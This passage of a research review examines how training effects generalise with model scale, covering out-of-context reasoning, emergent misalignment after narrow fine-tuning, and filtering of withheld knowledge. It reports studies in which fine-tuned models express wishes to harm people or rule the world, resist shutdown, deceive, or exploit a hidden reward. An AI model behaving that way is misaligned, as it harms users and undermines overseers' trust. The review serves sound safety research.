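Many of the other sentences were still relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and such partial matches became more common for reflexives as the training set grew. The results for facts were harder to interpret. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with only one name may have been useful, because a model can guess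 an answer from how often a name appears.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect of the related sentences directly. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained the model again. For every pattern and in all five models, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 similar sentences chosen at random, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that supported a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

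The influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test sentences in vocabulary as the random sentences were. But the influential sentences met some or all of a pattern's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random ones. So even a very small model can learn from shared structure when the words differ, at least in grammar.

This seems to conflict with what Grosse and colleagues found at 810 million parameters, but the two teams measured different things. Dai and colleagues measured a model's preference between two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A text that merely shares words with both would do little to change that preference. Grosse and colleagues measured the probability of a whole answer, which a text can raise just by making one phrase in it more likely. This choice may explain some of their smallest model's apparent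 literalness. Grammatical patterns are also far more common than reflections on being shut down, so a small model has many more chances to learn them.

The retraining results justify some confidence in influence scores for large groups of texts, but less in scores for single passages. The single-passage scores are the main evidence that influence depends less on shared words and more on shared themes as models grow. Nobody appears to have tested this by retraining models of different sizes.

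### Why small models can still predict large ones

Developers often train small models on several datasets to choose the best dataset for a large model. This would work badly if models of different sizes learned very different things from the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their errors on six tests.

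The datasets that produced better small models mostly produced better large ones too. Errors in the 57-million-parameter models correlated closely with errors in the largest models, which had used 175 times as much training compute. This sometimes held even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The main exceptions were two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, on which the 40-million-parameter models' results predicted the larger models' results poorly.

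The results of Khaddaj and colleagues conflict little with the shift from words to themes that Grosse and colleagues found. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the whole training set and usually measured average error, whereas Grosse and colleagues ranked individual passages by their influence on one answer. Average error could fall in two models given more computer code, even if one learned common phrases and the other learned algorithms. The largest language model in the Khaddaj study is also slightly smaller than the smallest in the Grosse study.

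The effects of data changes can also be highly correlated between small and large models even if training examples reach further in the large ones. For example, three changes to the data might reduce a small model's error on a distant subject by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a large model's by 2, 4 and 6. The two sets of effects are perfectly correlated, but each effect is twice as large in the large model.

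A result on image classifiers is harder to reconcile with a shift. Influence scores from networks a thousandth of the size predicted the largest network's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did (0.19 against 0.21, where 1 is perfect). The training images that helped or hurt most also overlapped across sizes. But even the largest network's own scores left most of its behaviour unexplained, and the result may not hold for text. For language models, the safest reading is that small models can help predict which datasets will be useful overall, but may not show which passages a much larger model will learn from.

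### Acting on facts learned in training

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately has to combine her birth year with the list of winners without writing either down. Researchers can study this more carefully by training a model on invented facts, so they know where it learned them.

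Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The team then asked the models, in English, to reply as Pangolin, and counted a German reply as correct.

Repeating one description 300 times taught the model almost nothing it could act on. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. Varied descriptions evidently helped more than repetition, just as varied examples helped Li and Webb's small models learn abstract roles.

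Accuracy rose with model size in both families tested, GPT-3 (four sizes) and LLaMA (two sizes). All of the GPT-3 models could learn to recall the descriptions, but the smaller ones were worse at acting on them. Smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the instructions, so part of this gap reflects weaker skill at the tasks themselves rather than weaker transfer.

The problem became much harder when the model had to combine two facts. It learned that a company called Latent had made Pangolin and, from separate documents, that Pangolin answers in German. When the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, the best model was right 9% of the time.

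Even a weak ability of this kind can change what later training does. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for positive film reviews, with a much larger hidden reward for writing in German. After 500 steps of this training, a model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin had found the hidden reward and was replying in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without those descriptions never found it.

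### Naming a hidden city

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could work out a fact that no training document states. In its best-known task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single distance was enough to identify it. The model then had to name the city without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

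There were five tasks in all:

| Task | Training examples | What the model has to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The hidden city | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but models usually distinguished a 70% bias from an 80% bias |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | Each function's definition | GPT-3.5 defined most simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
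| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred. When asked about food in the hidden city, it gave the right option an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. It was much worse at combining two things it had inferred, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another.

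The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although training had always presented the input first. Berglund and colleagues had found the opposite with facts about people. After learning that a named person was the mayor of a town, a model was no more likely to give that name when asked for the town's mayor. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the models already knew how to invert functions. If so, how far a training example's effect reaches depends partly on what the model can already do with that kind of information.

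Putting training examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on them. With prompting alone, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the locations, coins and parity tasks. The comparison was uneven, because the prompt held at most 200 examples and fine-tuning used thousands, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. People in the radiation experiments did much better when they knew which story to use, but these models gained no advantage from having the evidence in the prompt without room to reason about it. Tests of in-prompt transfer can therefore underestimate transfer from training as well as overestimate it.

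### Weaker and stronger models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training task, so its advantage there came from working out and using the hidden information. *Connecting the Dots* treats this only as a sign that the ability may improve with scale, because the two models could differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size.

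The training settings add to the uncertainty because the researchers chose them using GPT-3.5 alone, which may have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), which fine-tuned models on paired facts about 100 fictitious people, found the results sensitive to the learning rate, so it tried six rates for each model and kept the best result. Comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could make the trend look steeper or flatter than it is.

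*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reverses the chatbot experiment, which makes the test harder. It taught OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini about three chatbots, then showed the models examples of one chatbot's behaviour and asked them for their own name. To answer, a model has to infer the best explanation for the evidence, which philosophers call abduction. After seeing Pangolin's German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% before it had seen any. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that answers yes-or-no questions wrongly and another, Axolotl, that prefers words beginning with a vowel. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

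Imran and colleagues then trained the models in stages to use more words beginning with a vowel. GPT-4o reached 50% after four stages if it had already been trained on descriptions of Axolotl, and after seven if it had not. The descriptions did not significantly help GPT-4o mini. The team suspects that model size explains the difference, which is plausible, but one success with three chatbots is weak evidence for a trend. It is also uncertain why GPT-4o learned faster with the descriptions. It called itself Axolotl more often over the first two stages but mostly less often after that, even as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's.

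These models are old, and results from 2023 may be a poor guide to what newer ones can do. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans describe earlier evidence on whether models can combine two facts without written reasoning as mixed and inconclusive. Evans calls more recent blog posts on the subject a notable update. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, whose tests include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini models, finds that recent models can combine two or three known facts before writing anything.

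Success at two steps rose smoothly when the prompt repeated the question or included filler, such as counting to 300. Neither adds information, so the gain probably comes from the extra computation a model can do while processing a longer prompt. Like written reasoning, this extra computation could widen a model's transfer radius without further training. A test that only forbids written reasoning does not control for it.

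### A hidden fact and a transferable relation

The model needs many pieces of evidence to work out that City 50337 is Paris, but all of them are about the same city, and the model already knows Paris. Questions about the city's food are fairly different from a list of distances, but answering them doesn't require the model to apply the pattern of distances to something else, as analogical transfer would.

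A model may need only a fairly simple internal change to learn a hidden fact. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined several of the published tasks and found that a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations, could also produce out-of-context reasoning. Fine-tuning on distances might work in a similar way, by linking a new name to the model's existing representation of Paris. Adding a fixed vector can also complete an analogy, as in the transformers that Minegishi and colleagues trained, but only after the model has arranged the two domains in matching ways. The hidden-city task does not test this arrangement, which is the hard part of analogy.

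Tests of logical relations come somewhat closer to testing analogical transfer. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, taught models statements such as "a < b" and "b < c", then tested whether they could conclude that a < c without those statements in the prompt. In one method, they trained only the embeddings of the new symbols. The model then had to apply what it already knew about "less than" to unfamiliar objects. But the training statements named the relation, so the model did not have to notice that two different-looking situations shared it.

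The two abilities would cause different problems for a developer who withholds dangerous material from training. If a model can piece together a missing fact, the developer may be able to find the remaining clues and remove them too. *Connecting the Dots* names descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as a possible source of such clues. If a model can instead borrow a method from a harmless field, the training data may contain no clues about the dangerous subject to find. The size comparisons in these experiments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, mostly concern missing or scattered facts. They give some reason to expect larger models to fill such gaps better, but the experiments did not test whether larger models apply relations to more distant domains.

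## Broad effects of fine-tuning on a narrow task

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow, flawed task can lead to broad harmful behaviour. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the best-known case of behaviour transferring between tasks that look very different. If larger models can apply relations to less similar tasks, they might also be more prone to emergent misalignment, although causes other than analogy could produce the same trend.

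### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not, so training on code alone did not cause the effect.

How often misaligned answers appeared depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The table gives average alignment scores (100% is best)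 for five of those eight questions.

| Subject of the question | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wish | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| Being ruler of the world | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| Making a quick buck | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| Feeling bored | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Having had enough of a husband | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. OpenAI reports that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects had this effect, while correct answers did not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs, and in models that have had no safety training.

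### Model size and insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein also provide the main evidence on model size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. The open models came from four families and had 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model with two random seeds, although one result is missing.

The test has 240 unfinished sentences, 30 on each of eight subjects such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, and the insecure version wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. Bold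 marks a statistically significant gap in the expected direction.

| Open model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | **3.06** | **4.42** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | **2.29** |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | **1.02** | **1.21** |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | **2.06** |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
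| Qwen3 30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | **1.00** |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | not available |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38 points. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap when GPT-4o is included, using an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for its size. When they trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

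### How far to trust the correlation

The trend for insecure code depends heavily on a few large models. Recalculating the correlation from the published gaps gives about 0.79 for all 13 models, somewhat higher than the reported figure. For the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, it is only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which Schreiber and Goldstein read as showing that larger models were less misaligned. That correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and a study of that kind had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real trend of that strength. So there is no reliable evidence of a trend in either direction among smaller models trained on insecure code.

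The ranking of models by size also depends on which parameters are counted. Some of these models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein count them all. Counting only the parameters used for each token would make the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models the largest open models in the study.

The gap also grows with size within two model families, so differences between families do not seem to explain the whole trend. Averaged over the seeds, it rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion in the untuned Llama 3.1 models. However, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and has an average gap of about zero, so differences in later training can matter as much as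 a large difference in size.

The learning rate is a more serious problem. Schreiber and Goldstein used standard rules of thumb to choose each model's rate, so it varied between models. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, its gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, although it still learned 97.7% of the coding task. That drop is larger than the whole gap in most of the open models.

They also trained every open model for about 40 steps, however quickly it learned. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task and still showed no significant misalignment. It then trained for another 32 steps on the same kind of data. Larger models may therefore have become more misaligned partly because they learned the task sooner and trained for longer afterward.

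### Stronger learning or wider spread

A large model could become more misaligned than a small one because it learned the narrow behaviour more thoroughly, or because the behaviour spread further once learned. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these two explanations. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and several other settings.

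For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{far}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{near}})$$

Here $p_{\text{near}}$ is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{far}}$ is the share on another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, stretching out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope $\beta$ is how quickly $p_{\text{far}}$ rises with $p_{\text{near}}$ on this scale.

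Suppose $\alpha$ is −1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8. Near rates of 50%, 90% and 99% then correspond to far rates of 7%, 32% and 64%. As the near rate rises from 90% to 99%, the far rate rises by 32 points. This may help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear only after the models had almost finished learning to write insecure code.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mostly by reducing what the model learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found much the same when they tried different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but was substantially better aligned elsewhere.

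A shared line also means that, for a given amount of near learning, the behaviour did not spread noticeably further in the larger models in the Mukherjee study. This is the best evidence so far on something like a relative transfer radius for behaviour, and it does not show that the radius widens with scale. But the largest model has only twice as many parameters as the smallest, and the slope was not the same for every model. When unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, one 7-billion-parameter model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. The slope could still rise between 14 billion and 671 billion parameters.

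Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results slightly favor the explanation that larger models learn a lesson more strongly over the explanation that they generalize it more widely. If larger models differed mainly in how widely they generalize, we would expect size to matter more for insecure code, which is much less closely related than reckless medical advice to the test sentences about harm and safety. But size correlated more strongly with misalignment in the medical case. This is only weak evidence, because the correlation for code depends on so few models.

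### Broad effects in small models

Even very small models can change broadly after narrow training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find datasets that change a model's behaviour outside the training subject. The search targeted eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and acting as if it were the 19th century. It used Qwen3 1.7B and found 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Many looked as natural as ordinary fine-tuning data.

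The researchers then trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. Of the datasets, 72% significantly raised the target behaviour in all five models. The share was 85% for the 19th-century behaviour and 55% for encouraging drunk driving. A threshold of 200 billion parameters therefore cannot apply to broad side effects in general, even if something like it holds for insecure code.

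These results cannot show whether the effects grow with model size. The search kept only datasets that worked on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it would have missed any that affect only larger models. Ye and colleagues also counted every significant effect regardless of its size. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the team trained the model again.

The study shows how hard side effects are to foresee. When machine-learning researchers read the datasets and tried to name a behaviour the data would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recent OpenAI model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

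Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, discussed model size in a mid-2026 interview. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary, he thinks stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. The results for insecure code and medical advice support this, but the studies do not separate a model's strength from how quickly and thoroughly it learned the narrow task.

### Dependence on the data and the questions

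The choice of dataset can easily affect misalignment more than model size does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and statements of unpopular taste as computer code, and turned insecure code into ordinary requests for advice. The content stayed the same, but the code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. A comparison of model sizes that uses only insecure code may therefore underestimate the effect in small models.

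Li and colleagues also measured how the effect fell with distance from the training data. They used six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning the models, they recorded each one's internal activity on the questions and the training data. The further the activity for a question was from the average for the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

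This resembles a transfer radius, except that it measures distance inside the model rather than on the surface. One weakness of the measure is that in three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem, and harm still fell with distance. Nobody appears to have compared how steeply harm falls in small and large models, which would be a fairly direct test of whether the radius widens with scale.

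The choice of questions also affects what counts as misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* uses the example of a model that has learned to give risky financial advice and does so even when asked "What is your wish?". The essay calls this overfitting and reserves the term "emergent misalignment" for a general shift in personality. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a small model might repeat its training material everywhere while a large one changes more deeply, and a single misalignment score would not distinguish between the two.

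### Outdated bird names

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have broad effects even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples to use bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

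Other narrow datasets also had broad effects. A model trained on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The team reproduced some of the results on open models, so the effect is not unique to GPT-4.1, but these experiments were not designed to measure how the effect changes with model size.

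Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in terms of probability. Let $D$ be the training data, $C$ a model that acts as if it were the 19th century on every subject, and $B$ a model that does so only when asked about birds. Both fit the data about equally well, so $P(D \mid C) \approx P(D \mid B)$. It follows that

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} \approx \frac{P(C)}{P(B)}$$

The two fit the fine-tuning data equally well, so the outcome depends on which was more likely beforehand. GPT-4.1 had already been trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers ($C$), and probably on none by someone who spoke like one only when naming birds ($B$). If $C$ was 100 times as likely as $B$ before fine-tuning, it is still 100 times as likely afterward. The team offers this explanation after the fact and does not think it can predict the effect of a new dataset.

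### A relation, a persona or a loss of alignment

The bird experiment is much closer to out-of-context reasoning. It is not analogy in Gentner's sense, because naming birds and counting states have no system of relations in common. They are linked by a period of history, which the model infers from the birds' names and then applies elsewhere.

Insecure code is a better candidate for analogical transfer. In the training examples, an assistant harms someone who relies on it, and a model could apply that relation to medicine, money or politics. If it does, the effect should be strongest where someone is relying on the model, and a larger model should retain more of the effect in subjects far from code. In the GPT-4o replication, misalignment increased most on a test of deception, which is consistent with this. But on the eight questions, the model changed most when asked about its own wishes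 and about ruling the world, and least when a bored or unhappily married user was seeking help, which is nearly the opposite of what analogical transfer would produce. Eight hand-picked questions cannot settle the matter, but they give little support to analogy as the main explanation.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a persona, a pattern of character that the model learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this by identifying a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Strengthening the feature increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) helps explain why fine-tuning might produce a broad change rather than a narrow one. A model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but this requires a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere.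 General misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance.

On the persona account, a model has to be large enough to have learned the relevant character. For a simple one, such as a speaker from the 19th century, 1.7 billion parameters seem to be enough. Beyond that point, greater size could broaden or narrow the effects of fine-tuning. A larger model might recognise a persona from subtler clues, but it might also more easily learn an exception that applies only to birds.

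Li and colleagues object to the persona account. After fine-tuning, harm fell clearly with distance from the insecure-code data, but when they told models to act evil or showed them examples of evil answers, harm had no consistent relation to that distance. They also found that the internal directions associated with misalignment differed between datasets. Removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised misalignment in a medical-advice model from 4.48% to 15.28%. These results count against a single evil persona that takes over completely, but they are compatible with several personas, or with one that is more active on questions like those in the training data.

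A third explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the model partly returns to its pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this. Fine-tuned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model, though the average correlation was only about 0.3. They also saw some broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, so even good data may do some damage, though they saw more after training on the lowest-rated answers.

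Erosion of safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in models that had none. The three models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found it with only one seed were all base models, which have not been tuned to act as assistants. If erosion were the main cause, the damage should depend more on earlier safety training than on size. Models that started out better aligned did deteriorate more after training on insecure code. But their starting alignment did not predict the gap between the versions trained on insecure and secure code, so the greater deterioration seems to reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general.

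The persona account currently fits the widest range of results, provided that a persona can be partial and vary by subject. To test for analogy, researchers could train models of several sizes until they all showed the narrow behaviour equally often. They could then check whether the behaviour spread more to subjects involving a person who relies on the model than to subjects without such a person that are equally distant from the training task, and whether this difference grew with model size.

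### Early stopping and inoculation

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during training and looked for the latest one with no significant misalignment. In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, those copies had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. A copy with no significant misalignment could still have been unsafe, especially as the method selects the latest copy that passes.

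When the early-stopped models were told to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to its fully trained insecure-code version (74%). Qwen3 235B behaved much more like its fully trained version. Early stopping may therefore have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen. For medical advice, early stopping did not work at all on the main alignment test. Misalignment appeared, on average, after the models had made about 39% of their progress, and no copy was both safe and at least 90% trained.

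Inoculation prompting changes the training data instead. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then omit it when the model is in use. Training can then tie the bad behaviour to the instruction, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although suitable prompts could still bring much of it back. Betley and colleagues expect the method to help with their datasets too, but note that developers would have to know in advance which trait to name. Few people would predict, for example, that training on a list of birds could make a model behave as if it were in the 19th century.

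Another option is to fine-tune a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found could reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers had removed that difference, they could move models in and out of misalignment repeatedly.

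Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope of their line, not just a model's position on it, by training only three neighbouring layers of each model. For the spread from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. A model could therefore learn the narrow behaviour well and spread it less. The method did not work for excessive flattery, which spread to other subjects almost one for one whichever layers they trained.

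## Whether larger models make up for withheld training data

A model that generalises further might rebuild knowledge that developers filtered out of its pretraining data. The worry is that a filtered model's ability on the removed subject keeps rising with scale until it is good enough to be dangerous, even though nobody has added any text on that subject. This is a claim about the absolute transfer radius. It could be true even if the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one as both get larger, so measuring only the gap between them cannot settle it.

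### A withheld chess skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran the closest test of this worry so far. They left the training text intact but stopped correcting the model's predictions wherever the text required a chosen skill. Their chess models read games as lists of moves, and the chosen skill was responding to check, which comes up on about 7% of boards. They did the same for skills in Othello, molecular formulas, nested brackets and web text. The chess models had between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main series of web-text models had between 20 million and 7 billion.

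Models were compared at the same background loss, which is the prediction error, in nats, on everything except the withheld skill. Larger models usually predict everything better, so this comparison separates the effect of a skill's own examples from the effect of general progress. Chess models trained on 10% of the examples needed a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 nats lower to reach the same level of skill as models trained on all of them. This gap hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters.

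A simple formula describes the effect of withholding a share of the examples:

$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0)$$

Here $f$ is the share of examples kept, and the odds are the probability of a legal escape from check divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in check. All the models have the same background loss, so $\text{odds}(0)$ measures what a model learns about check from the rest of its training data. The formula worked well for check and country capitals in the 7-billion-parameter models, but less well for the other skills unless Marosi and Antal adjusted it.

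As the background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of success rose about fivefold for a model with all the examples and about 1.5-fold for a model with none. If the first model starts at 80% and the second at 40%, they end at about 95% and 50%. The model with no examples improves by ten points, but its odds fall from a sixth of the other model's to a twentieth. By the formula, a model with 10% of the examples would go from 50% to 74%, so a small leak in a filter matters more as models improve.

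The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than this result supports. The models did learn something about check from general progress, but that contribution shrank relative to what they would have learned from the withheld examples. At a given background loss, the contribution also showed no trend with model size. Larger models learned more about check from other positions mainly because they had made more progress overall.

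### Games in which nobody gives check

The models in that experiment were not trained to predict replies to check, but they could still read them. For a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on the 9% of games in which no check occurs. They then tested the models on pairs of positions, comparing the same two quiet moves in each. Only the first move gets the king out of check in one position, and only the second does in the other. A model passes if it prefers the legal move in both positions, so a model that always favours the same move fails. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

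| Parameters | Trained without checks | Trained on all games | Share of score kept | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 65% | 93% | 69% | 7.6 |
| 24 million | 70% | 96% | 73% | 10.4 |
| 64 million | 75% | 97% | 77% | 11.6 |
| 163 million | 78% | 97% | 80% | 9.1 |

The filter missed no examples here, the prompt gave no sample replies, and the models had no tools, so the scores come close to measuring a transfer radius. Larger models did better and kept a larger share of the fully trained score. But the fully trained models scored close to the maximum, and the odds ratio between them and the models with withheld data was no smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. The evidence for a wider absolute radius is therefore stronger than the evidence for a wider relative one. Marosi and Antal ran only one model per size, and even the largest is tiny by current standards.

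The surface distance is also short, because players avoid moves that would expose the king even in games without a check. When Marosi and Antal switched off the correction on those related positions too, the estimated contribution of the rest of the training data fell by 63%. It fell by 19% or 33% when they switched off the correction on random groups of positions.

Among other things, the models lacked the rule that a player must respond to check at all. A 64-million-parameter model that had never been corrected on check gave 48% of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were safe, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. Among the legal replies, however, its top choice matched the player's actual move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

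Other results show how narrow this transfer can be. In the text notation for molecules, a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. A model with no training on these digits gave the right one a probability of 0.04%, presumably because it is hard to infer from the rest of the notation. In another experiment, a small chess model that had never seen a check learned from 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only legal reply.

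### Removing Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model

Marosi and Antal also filtered a whole subject, the programming language Rust, by cutting Rust documents to 3% of their usual share in the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. This model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same background loss. Of the Rust functions that the filtered model wrote, 18% compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

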